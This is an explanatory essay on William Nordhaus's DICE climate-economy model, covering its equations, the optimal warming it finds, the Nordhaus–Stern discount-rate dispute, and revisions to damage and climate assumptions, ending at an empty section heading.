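# The economically optimal level of global warming in Nordhaus's DICE model

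## How DICE finds an optimal temperature, and what it found

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is a computer model that weighs the cost of cutting greenhouse-gas emissions against the damage from global warming. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, developed it around 1990 and kept revising it up to the last version, DICE-2023. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, jointly with Paul Romer, and died on 30 October 2026. DICE became the most widely used model of its kind, and the Obama and Biden administrations drew on it in their policymaking. In *Remembering William Nordhaus, with Robert Stavins*, a November 2026 podcast episode from Resources for the Future, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins attributed part of that success to Nordhaus giving away the code from the beginning, so that anyone who disliked an assumption could change it and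 rerun the model.

The most disputed result from DICE is that warming on the optimal emissions path reaches about 3.5 °C above pre-industrial levels in 2100 in DICE-2016, and 2.6 °C in DICE-2023. Both figures exceed the limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C.

DICE is an integrated assessment model, meaning that it represents the economy and the climate in one set of equations. Economic activity produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces economic output.

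The economic case for intervening to cut emissions is that emitters don't pay for the harm they cause. A power company that burns coal keeps the revenue, while the harm from its carbon dioxide spreads over the whole planet and the next few centuries. Economists call such an unpaid side effect an externality. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) gave the example of a country that spends $100 on cutting emissions. Global damage falls by $200, but the country itself gets only $20 of that benefit, so it will tend to leave the job to others. A charge on every ton of carbon dioxide, equal to the harm that ton does, would make emitters pay for the damage. DICE estimates how large that charge should be and how warm the world would get if everyone paid it.

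### Round the loop

The model advances in five-year steps and treats the world as a single economy that makes a single good. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, set out the equations of DICE-2023; Lint Barrage is an economist at ETH Zurich. Gross world output Y comes from capital K, labour L and a productivity factor A:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

The modellers fix the paths of population and productivity in advance. Both rise, so people in 2100 are far richer than people today. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the 2023 working paper that preceded the published version, Barrage and Nordhaus projected that world output would grow from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100 under current policy.

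Output brings emissions with it:

E = (σ × Y + emissions from land use) × (1 − μ)

Here σ is the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output, which falls by 1.5% a year at first even without climate policy. Climate policy sets μ, the emissions control rate, which is 0 when nobody makes any effort to cut emissions and 1 when net emissions are zero. The same rate applies to the other greenhouse gases that people can control, such as methane.

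The carbon dioxide then enters four notional reservoirs that drain at different speeds, and the share that stays in the air grows as the land and oceans fill up. Extra heat rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds the same amount. A doubling eventually warms the surface by 3.0 °C. With the time lags in the working paper, about 1.7 °C of that warming arrives within two decades and the remaining 1.3 °C over centuries, as the deep ocean warms.

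Warming T feeds back into the economy through the damage function:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Ω is the share of output that climate change destroys, including some losses without a market price, such as damage to health, where estimates exist. It is 3.1% at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Because the formula squares the temperature, damage rises smoothly, with no jump at 2 °C, and each degree destroys more output than the one before. Warming from 1 °C to 2 °C adds about 1% of output to the loss, and warming from 3 °C to 4 °C adds about 2.4%.

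Cutting emissions has its own price:

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

Λ is the abatement cost as a share of output, and θ is the share needed to eliminate net emissions. θ falls from 11% in 2020 to 2.7% in 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper. The exponent makes each further cut cost more than the last, so halving net emissions costs about a sixth as much as eliminating them.

Both losses come off gross output, leaving net output Q:

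Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y

People consume part of Q and invest the rest, which becomes the next period's capital, and the loop starts again. What remains is to score the whole path. The score is a sum of welfare over all periods:

W = Σ L(t) × U(c(t)) × Π(t), with U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Welfare in each period is the population L times the utility U that each person gets from consumption per head, c. The elasticity η sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With the DICE-2016 value of 1.45, a dollar given to someone twice as rich as another person counts for a little over a third as much as a dollar given to the poorer one. The discount factor Π shrinks over time, and how fast it should shrink is the most contested choice in the model.

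### Where the search stops

A solver searches for the saving rates and emissions control rates that maximize W. The optimal temperature is a result of those control rates, not an input to the model. Barrage and Nordhaus could run eleven scenarios over 500 years in 12 seconds on a good personal computer.

The *cost-benefit optimum* is the path that scores highest in DICE when the modeller imposes no temperature limit, and *optimal warming* is the temperature rise on that path in a stated year, usually 2100. Nordhaus used to call the path simply "optimal", but he and Barrage added "cost-benefit" for DICE-2023 to make clear that it depends on putting a money value on the impacts. The path also assumes that every country charges the same carbon price from 2025, an assumption they call highly optimistic.

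Suppose that on some path the last ton cut in a given year costs $40 and prevents later damage worth $60 today. Cutting one more ton would raise W, so that path is not the best one. If the last ton instead costs $90 and prevents the same $60 of damage, emitting it and spending the money elsewhere would raise W. The search stops when the last ton cut costs as much as the damage it prevents, because neither change would then help.

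The damage side of that balance is the *social cost of carbon*, the present value of the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. In the notation of the model:

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) / (∂W/∂C)

The numerator is the welfare lost from one more ton of emissions. Dividing it by the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption in the same year converts it into dollars. Nordhaus recalled puzzling over this ratio when it first appeared on a printout in 1975, as an automatic by-product of the optimisation. By 1977 he had recognised it as a carbon tax.

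Differentiating the abatement cost formula gives the cost of avoiding the last ton, which is the "backstop price" times μ^1.6. The backstop price is the cost per ton of replacing the last fossil fuels with carbon-free technology. In DICE-2023 it is $515 in 2050, and the optimal path avoids 39% of emissions that year (μ = 0.39). The formula therefore gives $114 a ton, compared with the carbon price of $115 that Barrage and Nordhaus report. The social cost of carbon on the same path in 2050 is $125, so the cost of avoiding the last ton is close to the damage that ton would do, but not equal to it.

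### The optimum, version by version

| Model run | Optimal warming in 2100 | Later on the same path |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | about 3.5 °C | above 4 °C by 2200 |
| Nobel lecture (variant of DICE-2016) | "over 3°C" | about 4 °C in 2150, as read from its chart |
| Nobel lecture, damages 3.5 times higher | 3 °C | |
| DICE-2023, working paper | 2.73 °C | 2.78 °C in 2150 |
| DICE-2023, published | 2.6 °C | |

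The DICE-2016 figures come from *3.5 °C in 2100?* (2018), in which Boyce, an economist, and Bradley, a climate scientist, criticised the result. They pointed out that the earth was last that warm about 3.2 million years ago, when seas were at least six metres higher than now. Hänsel and colleagues, in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, found that the economy on this path decarbonises only in the next century, which explains why the temperature keeps climbing after 2100.

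The fall from 3.5 °C to 2.6 °C between versions followed several simultaneous revisions, including a damage coefficient almost twice as large and the addition of more gases that policy can control.

These are all values for 2100. In the text of his Nobel lecture, Nordhaus put the optimum at "over 3°C in 2100". Warming passes 4 °C by 2100 on a different path, in which governments do almost nothing. A well-known charge against Nordhaus goes wrong by leaving out the year. *Der Mann, der 4 Grad Erderwärmung für optimal hielt* ("The man who thought 4 degrees of warming optimal"), Hauser's (2026) obituary of Nordhaus in the German magazine *Surplus*, says that he used the lecture to call warming of up to 4 °C "economically optimal".

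The 4 °C figure probably comes from a chart in Nordhaus's lecture slides, *Climate Change* (2018), which plots temperatures out to 2150. In *A Nobel Prize for the creator of an economic model*, the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy, a British research centre, read the optimal path as about 3 °C by 2100 and 4 °C by 2150. The summary at the head of *The Cost of Climate Change* (2019), an essay by the economist Steve Keen, also dates the 4 °C to the middle of the 22nd century. So the charge fairly describes where the DICE-2016 path was heading, but it is wrong about 2100. It does not fit DICE-2023 at all, because in the working paper the optimal path has nearly levelled off by 2150 and the concentration of carbon dioxide is already falling.

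### The Paris limits and a flat hilltop

Limiting warming to the optimal 2.6 °C would require much stricter policy than today's. In DICE-2023, continuing current policies indefinitely leads to 3.6 °C in 2100. The optimal path needs a carbon price of $115 a ton by 2050, compared with a world average of about $6 today. Barrage and Nordhaus compared four futures by the present value of all the consumption each allows. Current policy yields $6,540 trillion, and the last column shows how much each alternative adds.

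| Scenario | Warming in 2100 | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Damage in 2100, share of output | Gain in present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 3.6 °C | 10% | 4.4% | – |
| Paris pledges, extended | about 3 °C | 27% | 3.1% | $85.4 trillion |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 2.6 °C | 39% | 2.3% | $119.7 trillion |
| 2 °C limit | 2.0 °C | 55% | 1.4% | $107.3 trillion |

Holding warming to 2 °C thus yields $12.4 trillion less than the optimum, or about 0.2% of the total, but still achieves 90% of the available gain.

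In 2100, the optimal path loses 2.3% of output to damage and, by the abatement equation, spends about 1.7% on cutting emissions. The 2 °C path loses 1.4% and spends about 2.6%, so both paths leave about 96% of gross output. The extra cost of the 2 °C limit falls mainly in the decades before 2100, when clean technology is still expensive.

Barrage and Nordhaus explain the closeness by noting that "the wealth hill is flat at the policy maximum". Any smooth hill is flat at its very top, but this one is nearly flat over a strikingly wide range, with more than half a degree of warming making little difference to the score. The 0.2% gap is also small compared with the effect of revisions to the model. In the Barrage and Nordhaus working paper, the optimum gained $106.8 trillion and the 2 °C limit $82.8 trillion, a gap of $24 trillion. The published version, which appeared less than a year later,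 cut that gap by about half.

The model therefore gives little reason to recommend 2.6 °C over 2 °C. It gives much stronger support to the judgement that current policy is too weak, because the gain from moving to a stricter path is almost ten times the gap between the two stricter paths. However, all these runs assume the same carbon price in every country, and Nordhaus thought that realistic policies might double the cost of abatement. Uneven carbon prices would make the 2 °C path relatively more expensive than the table suggests.

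Barrage and Nordhaus call the 1.5 °C limit infeasible, since emissions would have to fall virtually to zero within five years. They estimate that this would take either a depression in which output drops by around 75%, or an implausible cut in emissions of at least half within a decade. Their conclusion depends partly on assumptions built into the model: the control rate can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years, warming may not exceed the limit even temporarily, and nobody cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. When they removed the limits on the control rate in a test run for the working paper, warming stayed within 1.5 °C, at a cost of almost $1,000 trillion in present value, about nine times the total gain from the optimal policy.

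### Fixed targets or a balance of costs

In his Nobel lecture, Nordhaus called setting temperature targets questionable "because it ignores the costs of attaining the goals", which he thought should be considered before choosing a target. He argued that if holding warming to 1.5 °C required deep cuts in living standards in poor countries, the policy would amount to burning down the village to save it. If it turned out to be easy, he said, the world should of course do it.

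Boyce and Bradley answer that the Paris target is based on safety, not efficiency. The UN climate convention commits its members to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate, without requiring that the benefits exceed the costs. They compare it with the American Clean Air Act, which directs regulators to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety" and does not ask them to weigh the cost. They admit that people can disagree about what is safe, but argue that a safety standard requires neither a price for lost ecosystems nor a discount rate. Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's climate advisory committee, made a similar argument when opponents of the country's 2050 net-zero law asked for more cost-benefit analysis first. He considered such modelling misguided where the uncertainty is this extreme (Turner 2019).

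The two positions are closer than they sound, because DICE can represent a temperature target as part of its damage function. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that a 2 °C cap has the same effect as a damage function with a sharp kink at 2 °C. The cap raises the social cost of carbon in 2020 from $50 to about $75. People who insist on it are acting as if warming beyond 2 °C did much more harm than DICE's standard damage function estimates. That is plausible, because the studies behind the function mostly leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, and the modellers add a rough allowance for such gaps.

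How large the omitted harms must be to justify a stricter limit depends on the version of DICE. Using DICE-2016, Nordhaus (2016), in *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change*, judged even 2 °C probably infeasible, and a limit of 2.5 °C needed a carbon price of about $1,000 a ton by 2050, roughly ten times the optimal one. In DICE-2023, a 2 °C limit costs a net $12.4 trillion in present value compared with the optimal policy, about a tenth of one year's world output. If the harms missing from the formula between 2 °C and 2.6 °C are worth more than that, the 2 °C limit is the better policy by Nordhaus's own method. A hard limit of 1.5 °C would be better only if the missing harms were worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

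## The discount rate: Nordhaus against Stern

Most of the cost of cutting emissions falls in the next few decades, while most of the damage from emissions falls much later. To compare the two, DICE converts future dollars into today's dollars with a discount rate. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at 1% a year, because $370,000 invested at 1% would grow to $1 million in that time. At 4.5%, it is worth about $12,000.

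The gap widens with time because discounting compounds. In the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a dollar of damage in 2295 is worth less than a tenth of a cent in 2015 at a 2.5% discount rate, and about one ten-thousandth of a cent at 5%.

Governments face the same problem when they put a price on carbon. The Obama administration estimated the social cost of carbon in 2020 at $42 a ton, the first Trump administration cut that to $7 or less, and the Biden administration raised it to $190. Kemp and Van Doren (2025) attribute much of this variation to the choice of discount rate.

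The best-known dispute about the discount rate began in 2006 with the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's report to the British government on the economics of climate change. Stern called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, using DICE, had recommended modest cuts that would deepen over time, and he thought Stern's discount rate explained most of the difference.

### The Ramsey rule

The discount rate in DICE follows a rule that Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928. It combines two reasons for giving a future dollar less weight. The first is pure time preference, at the rate ρ, which gives future people's welfare less weight simply because it comes later. The second is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them, and the elasticity η determines how much less.

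Suppose someone gives up a dollar this year and invests it at a return r. With DICE's utility function, an extra dollar is worth c₀^(−η) to a person who consumes c₀, so that is the welfare lost. Next year the investment pays 1 + r dollars to a person who consumes c₁. The trade leaves total welfare unchanged when

c₀^(−η) = (1 + r) × c₁^(−η) / (1 + ρ)

If consumption per head grows at the rate g, then c₁ = (1 + g) × c₀, and the condition becomes

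1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η

For small rates this is close to

r = ρ + η × g

An investment raises total welfare if it returns more than r and lowers it if it returns less. With the DICE-2016 values of ρ = 1.5% and η = 1.45, and growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 1.5% + 1.45 × 2% = 4.4%. Growth slows over the century in DICE, so the rate averages 4.2% between 2020 and 2100.

A high η represents a strong dislike of inequality, but in DICE it justifies less sacrifice by the present generation to help future victims of climate change. This is because the model has only one average person in each period, and that person gets richer over time, which makes the present generation the poorer one. DICE cannot represent a poor farmer in 2100 who loses a harvest and is worse off than the average person today.

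### Where the two sides differed

| | Stern Review | DICE-2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference, ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 1.45 |
| Growth of consumption per head | 1.3% | about 1.9% (implied by the average rate) |
| Discount rate on goods | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Value today of $1 million in 100 years | $249,000 | $16,000 |
| Weight on welfare 100 years from now | 90% | 23% |

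Even Stern's ρ is slightly above zero. *The DICE is loaded* (Da Costa, 2024) explains that it represents a small probability that humanity dies out, in which case nobody would be left to benefit. A chance of 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century.

The discount rates differ by 2.8 percentage points. Half of that comes from the difference in ρ, and the rest comes from Stern's lower η and slower assumed growth. So someone who agrees with Stern about the moral standing of future people could still have a discount rate well above his.

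Stern concluded that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever". When he included a wider range of risks and impacts, the loss rose to 20% or more. He recommended stabilising greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 450 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, at a cost of about 1% of output a year. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, his damage estimates were higher than those of other economists at the time, many of whom responded with critiques.

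### Market returns or ethics

Nordhaus took the *descriptive* approach, which bases the discount rate on the returns people actually earn and accept. He argued that climate policy competes with other investments. Suppose $100,000 spent on cutting emissions today would prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years, a return of about 2.3% a year. The same $100,000 invested at 4.5% would grow to about $8.2 million, enough to pay for the damage and leave $7.2 million. Future generations would then be poorer if the money were spent on cutting emissions instead.

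Barrage and Nordhaus say they chose ρ and η to be consistent with market interest rates, risks and returns on capital. They add that this choice doesn't endorse the existing distribution of income, "just as a marine biologist normally makes no moral judgment" on what whales eat.

Stern took the *prescriptive* approach, which starts from what we owe to other people. A child born in 2100 will suffer from hunger or heat as much as a child born today, so being born later is no reason to count that suffering less. Market interest rates can't settle the matter, because they mostly reflect how living people trade off their own consumption now against consumption later in their lives, and people who aren't born yet don't take part in the market.

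The investment argument also works only if somebody sets up the fund, leaves it alone for a century and pays it out to the people whom climate change harms. No government can bind its successors to do that. If the money is spent on consumption instead, future people suffer the damage without compensation. Even a large fund may not make up for the loss of a coastline or a species.

In a 2007 review replying to Stern, Nordhaus imagined a fault in the climate system that would permanently reduce world consumption by 0.1% from 2200. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth giving up more than half of a year's world consumption today to prevent this loss. This is because with η = 1, losing 0.1% of income matters equally to rich and poor, so future people being richer is no reason to discount their loss. Only ρ discounts it, and at 0.1% a year, ρ hardly shrinks the loss even over centuries.

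A high discount rate can also give absurd answers. At a constant 4.5%, preventing a loss of $118 trillion around the year 2500, about as much as the whole world produced in 2015, would justify spending only about $33,000 today. The rate in DICE falls over time, so the model is less extreme. Any constant rate seems to give absurd answers over a long enough period, so such examples are weak evidence for either side.

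Another of Nordhaus's objections was that people don't save as if they shared Stern's values. If they did, they would save much more, and the extra capital would push returns down towards 1.4%. The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated how much more. In a simple economy where capital always earns 4% and technology never improves, the best saving rate is

s = (r − ρ) / (η × r) = (4% − 0.1%) / 4% = 97.5%

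No generation would agree to live on 2.5% of its output. Stern's defenders answered that this figure comes from leaving out technical progress, which makes future people richer even if nobody saves more for them.

DICE's production function supports Stern's defenders. With long-run growth of 2% a year and capital wearing out at 10% a year, Stern's parameters imply a saving rate of about 30%, compared with 25% for the DICE-2016 parameters. Returns fall as capital accumulates, so saving more soon brings little benefit. The objection still shows that Stern's parameters don't describe present behaviour, though Stern didn't intend them to.

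Nordhaus's most effective reply concerned η. When he put Stern's parameters into DICE, the optimal carbon price rose about tenfold. When he kept Stern's low ρ but raised η to around 3, which brought returns back in line with the market, the price fell almost to its original level. Stern's conclusion therefore requires a low η as well as equal weight for future people, and the argument that date of birth shouldn't matter doesn't determine η.

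Stern later also argued that the discount rate depends on growth, which in turn depends on the climate. If warming made people in 2150 poorer than people today, g would be negative and the Ramsey rule could give a discount rate below zero. This can hardly happen in DICE, because the modellers fix productivity growth in advance and climate damage takes only a few percent off a much larger economy.

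The descriptive approach is right that a society should prefer whichever investment does more for future generations, provided that they receive the proceeds. But it can't establish how much the present generation should leave them in total. Markets provide evidence of what people do, but using that evidence as a moral standard is itself a moral judgement. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) similarly describes the discount rate as a choice that researchers make.

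### How far the rate moves the optimum

Barrage and Nordhaus reran DICE-2023 with constant discount rates from 1% to 5%. The temperatures below come from the model's official manual of May 2024, as reproduced in the DICEModel.jl documentation, *DICE2023 (single region) Results*. DICEModel.jl is an independent version of the program that matches the official temperatures almost exactly.

| Discount rate | Warming in 2050 | Warming in 2100 | Warming in 2150 | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Social cost of carbon, 2020 |
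|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.97 °C | 2.93 °C | 3.24 °C | 29% | $32 |
| 4% | 1.95 °C | 2.77 °C | 2.84 °C | 36% | $49 |
| 3% | 1.90 °C | 2.49 °C | 2.26 °C | 47% | $87 |
| 2% | 1.84 °C | 2.07 °C | 1.73 °C | 66% | $176 |
| 1% | 1.84 °C | 1.81 °C | 1.49 °C | 72% | $485 |
| Standard run (4.5% at first, then falling) | 1.92 °C | 2.58 °C | 2.29 °C | 39% | $50 |

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% reduces optimal warming in 2100 by 1.1 °C and multiplies the social cost of carbon by fifteen. The temperature changes less partly because the world has already warmed by more than 1 °C and partly because DICE limits how quickly countries can cut emissions. At both 1% and 2%, the control rate rises as fast as the model allows until at least 2040. Without that limit, optimal warming at 1% would probably be even lower. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*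 (2026) describes the same effect in another model, where a higher discount rate may barely change paths that are already at their feasibility limits.

The limit also means that the discount rate has little influence on policy over the next few years in this version of DICE, so Nordhaus and Stern could have agreed on that policy. At every rate from 1% to 4%, the model's policy avoids about 24% of emissions in 2030, compared with 6% under current policy. The paths separate in the 2030s, but temperatures still differ by only 0.13 °C in 2050.

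Lower discount rates slightly raise emissions at the start. In 2025, emissions are about 9% higher with a 1% discount rate than in the standard run. The lower rate applies to every investment, so people save more and build a bigger economy before the emissions cuts take hold.

A modeller can reach almost any target by choosing the right parameters. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) uses a variant of DICE-2016 with values of ρ and η chosen solely to meet the Paris targets, and says that these values need not make economic sense. Setting ρ to 0.35% and η to 0.35 brings the optimum below 2 °C. Setting them to 0.12% and 0.12 brings it to 1.5 °C after a temporary overshoot, with matching assumptions about other gases. With an η of 0.12, an extra dollar for one person counts about three quarters as much as an extra dollar for someone a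 tenth as rich, compared with about 4% as much at the DICE-2016 value of 1.45.

### What the experts chose

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues ran an online survey of economists who had published on discounting, to find out whether Nordhaus or Stern was closer to expert opinion. They asked about each part of the Ramsey rule separately and about the overall rate for long-term public projects. Among the 173 experts whose values later studies have used, the median ρ was 0.5% and the median η was 1. Both are closer to Stern's values than to those in DICE-2016.

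The median overall rate was 2%, but the answers varied widely. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports a mean of 2.27% with a standard deviation of 1.62 points, and a mean η of 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.85. In the table above, a rate one standard deviation above the mean, about 3.9%, corresponds to warming of about 2.7 °C in 2100, compared with 2.1 °C for the median rate.

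The survey undermines the idea that Stern's low ρ was eccentric, though it can't show which ethical view is correct, and specialists in discounting have no special authority over what people today owe future generations. The US Environmental Protection Agency later adopted a near-term rate of 2% as its central value, which corresponds to ρ = 0.2% and η = 1.24, according to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025).

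The survey asked for a rate on projects without risk, however, and the last version of DICE treats climate policy as a risky investment.

### From impatience to risk

In the 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus still based the discount rate on market interest rates. Because those rates had fallen, they lowered ρ from 1.5% to 1.0% and raised η slightly to 1.5. The average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 was 3.9%, compared with 4.2% in DICE-2016.

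The published version of 2024 uses a different method. It replaces ρ with an adjusted rate that changes over time:

ρ*(t) = ρ − ½ × η² × σ² × t + β × π

The middle term allows for uncertainty about economic growth. σ is the standard deviation of the average growth rate, which Barrage and Nordhaus set at 1 percentage point a year. To see why uncertainty lowers the discount rate, suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 4%. A payment of $1 million in 100 years is then worth either $370,000 or $20,000 today, or $195,000 on average. This is equivalent to discounting at a known rate of 1.65%, well below the 2.5% midpoint. Over 200 years, the equivalent rate falls to 1.35%, because the 4% case contributes almost nothing to the average. *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, by Newell, Pizer and Prest, draws on a large literature with the same result.

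The last term, β × π, adjusts for risk. π is the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets, which Barrage and Nordhaus put at 5% a year. β is the *climate beta*, which measures how closely the payoff from cutting emissions tracks the overall economy. A β of 1 means that cutting emissions is as risky as an average investment, while a β of 0 means that the payoff is unrelated to the economy and no adjustment for risk is needed. Barrage and Nordhaus chose 0.5.

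With a risk-free return of 2%, the near-term discount rate is therefore

2% + 0.5 × 5% = 4.5%

More than half of this rate is now the risk premium. The model's published code sets ρ at 0.1% and η at 0.95, very close to Stern's 0.1% and 1, so impatience adds almost nothing to the rate. (*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* attributes the working paper's values of 1.0% and 1.5 to the published version, but with growth near 2% these would give a risk-free rate of 4%, twice the rate Barrage and Nordhaus state.) With η at 0.95, the uncertainty term lowers the rate by about 0.4 percentage points over 80 years.

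Whether a premium is justified depends on whether emissions cuts are worth more in a rich future or a poor one. In DICE, damage is a percentage of output, so a ton of carbon dioxide does more harm in dollars if the future turns out rich. Emissions cuts, like shares, then pay most when people need the money least, so a positive β makes sense. But if severe climate change makes the future poor, cuts are worth most in the worst outcomes. They then act as insurance, β could be negative, and the discount rate should be lower than 2%.

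Barrage and Nordhaus concede that estimates of the climate beta "have a thin empirical basis". They also point to the equity-premium puzzle, which is that shares have historically earned far more than bonds, and standard theories of risk don't easily explain the gap. If economists don't know why investors have received such a large premium, it is hard to be confident that climate investments should be required to earn half of it.

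The results depend a good deal on the value of β. If β were zero, the near-term rate would fall to 2%. The run with a constant 2% rate gives a rough idea of the result, with warming of 2.1 °C in 2100 instead of 2.6 °C and a social cost of carbon of $176 instead of $50. Barrage and Nordhaus report that the 2 °C target passes the cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 2%.

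## Damages, climate physics and abatement costs

Changing inputs other than the discount rate can also move the optimum into the Paris range. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel and colleagues kept Nordhaus's values of ρ and η but revised DICE-2016's damage function, climate equations and assumptions about how emissions can fall. These changes lowered optimal warming in 2100 from 3.5 °C to 2.0 °C.

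### Where the damage figure comes from

Barrage and Nordhaus built the DICE-2023 damage figure, 3.1% of output at 3 °C, from three parts. A review of published studies gives 1.6%. A separate study of tipping points, which are abrupt and hard-to-reverse changes in the climate system, adds 1%. The last 0.5% is their judgement about impacts that the studies omit or that can't yet be measured. They assume each part grows with the square of the temperature, so the total at 3 °C determines the whole curve. Dividing 3.12% by 3² gives the coefficient of 0.003467.

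The increase in this coefficient from DICE-2016 is closer to 50% than to the near doubling that Barrage and Nordhaus describe. In DICE-2016, warming of 3 °C causes a loss of 2.12%, according to Hänsel and colleagues, and Nordhaus's Nobel lecture gives about 2%. For the coefficient to have almost doubled, the earlier loss would have to be about 1.6%.

The studies underlying the damage formula leave out harms such as biodiversity loss and social unrest. The formula itself makes damage depend only on the current temperature, so 3 °C of warming costs the same whether it arrives over 50 years or 300. It accounts only indirectly for seas that keep rising long after the temperature has settled.

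Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the damage formula for warming of up to 4 °C and warn against using it beyond that. The optimum is well below 4 °C, but the warning still matters because they measure the gains from climate policy against a current-policy path, which reaches 5.4 °C by 2150 in their working paper.

The review of damage studies behind DICE-2016 has also drawn criticism. Nordhaus had relied on surveys by the economist Richard Tol until other researchers found statistical errors in them. He then reviewed 36 studies himself and treated their estimates as independent, although several came from the same small group of authors. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner redid the analysis to correct for duplicates and omitted variables. Their preferred estimate, which includes a 25% markup for missing non-market damage, is a loss of 6.7% at 3 °C, about three times the DICE-2016 figure. Hänsel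 and colleagues, who include Sterner, adopted this higher estimate.

### How much each ton warms the planet

DICE-2016 overstated the warming from each ton of carbon dioxide on low-emission paths. Land and oceans absorb a smaller share of emissions as they take up more carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon is still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons. DICE-2016 used fixed absorption rates, which Nordhaus seems to have fitted to the larger pulse. That pulse is about five times the total emissions the Paris targets allow, so the model left too much carbon dioxide in the air under strict policies.

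Hänsel and colleagues replaced these equations with the carbon cycle from FAIR, a simple climate model, and Barrage and Nordhaus later did the same in DICE-2023. In their version, the carbon R in each of four reservoirs changes by

ΔR = ξ × E − R / (α × τ)

ξ is the share of emissions E that enters the reservoir, and τ sets how long the carbon stays there. The new element is α, which rises with the temperature and with the amount of carbon that land and oceans have already absorbed. As α rises, every reservoir drains more slowly.

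DICE-2016 also had the surface warming too slowly in the first years and the deep ocean warming too fast over the following centuries. Hänsel and colleagues adjusted both speeds to match the average of large climate models, but left the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3.1 °C.

With Nordhaus's discounting, the new carbon cycle lowered optimal warming in 2100 from 3.5 °C to 3.3 °C, and the new heat model lowered it to just under 3.0 °C. The social cost of carbon in 2020 fell from $39 to $25 because each ton emitted now did less harm, so the lower optimum was not the result of stricter policy.

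*Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* reports a similar result from a newer version of FAIR, with a median optimum of 2.9 °C in 2100. It also uses different population and output projections, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the climate equations. The remaining uncertainty about the climate has a large effect on the optimum, which ranged from 2.4 °C to 3.6 °C across 1,001 settings consistent with past observations.

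### From 3.5 °C to 2.0 °C

Hänsel and colleagues made their changes one after another and reran the model for each of the 173 experts in the discounting survey. They summarised the results with a "median path", which is the middle temperature from the 173 runs, and a "median view", which is a single run with the survey's median ρ and median η.

| Change, added to those above | Nordhaus's discounting | Median path | Median view | Expert views that stay below 2 °C |
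|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 3.5 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.4 °C | – |
| New carbon cycle | 3.3 °C | 2.9 °C | 2.4 °C | 6% |
| New heat model | 3.0 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.1 °C | 23% |
| Howard and Sterner's damages | 2.2 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.7 °C | 57% |
| Lower emissions of other gases | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.4 °C | about 75% |
| Carbon removal from 2050 | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.4 °C | 76% |
| Limits on the speed of cuts | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.4 °C | 76% |

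All temperatures are for 2100. In the final version, 32% of expert views also lead to warming below 1.5 °C.

With Nordhaus's discounting, the higher damages had the largest effect, lowering the optimum by 0.7 °C and tripling the social cost of carbon. In his Nobel lecture, Nordhaus tried damages 3.5 times higher than his standard ones and still found an optimum of 3 °C. Higher damages have less effect when the climate equations make low temperatures hard to reach, as his did.

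For the same reason, each change's contribution depends on the order in which the changes are made. In the original DICE-2016, switching from Nordhaus's discounting to the median view lowers the optimum by 1.1 °C. After the climate and damage updates, the same switch lowers it by only 0.5 °C, because each further tenth of a degree costs more to avoid as the optimum approaches today's temperature.

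The change to other gases is the weakest step. DICE-2016 treats methane and similar gases as a fixed input from outside the model. Hänsel and colleagues replaced it with a lower path from another model, in which the world pursues a strict climate target. They argue that these cuts would be worthwhile at the carbon prices they found, which is plausible. However, their model leaves out the cost of the cuts, which reduce warming by about a quarter of a degree.

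Carbon removal had surprisingly little effect on the optimal level of warming. DICE-2016 doesn't allow net emissions to fall below zero until 2160, and moving that date forward to 2050 changed the optimum by less than 0.1 °C. The change mainly delayed emissions cuts and passed more of the cost to later generations.

The limits on how fast emissions can fall hardly changed the temperature either, but they made the emissions paths more believable. Without them, some expert views implied a carbon-free economy by 2025, five years after the paper came out. Under the limits, the economy reaches zero emissions in 2065 with the median expert view and in 2090 with Nordhaus's discounting.

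### What changed in DICE-2023

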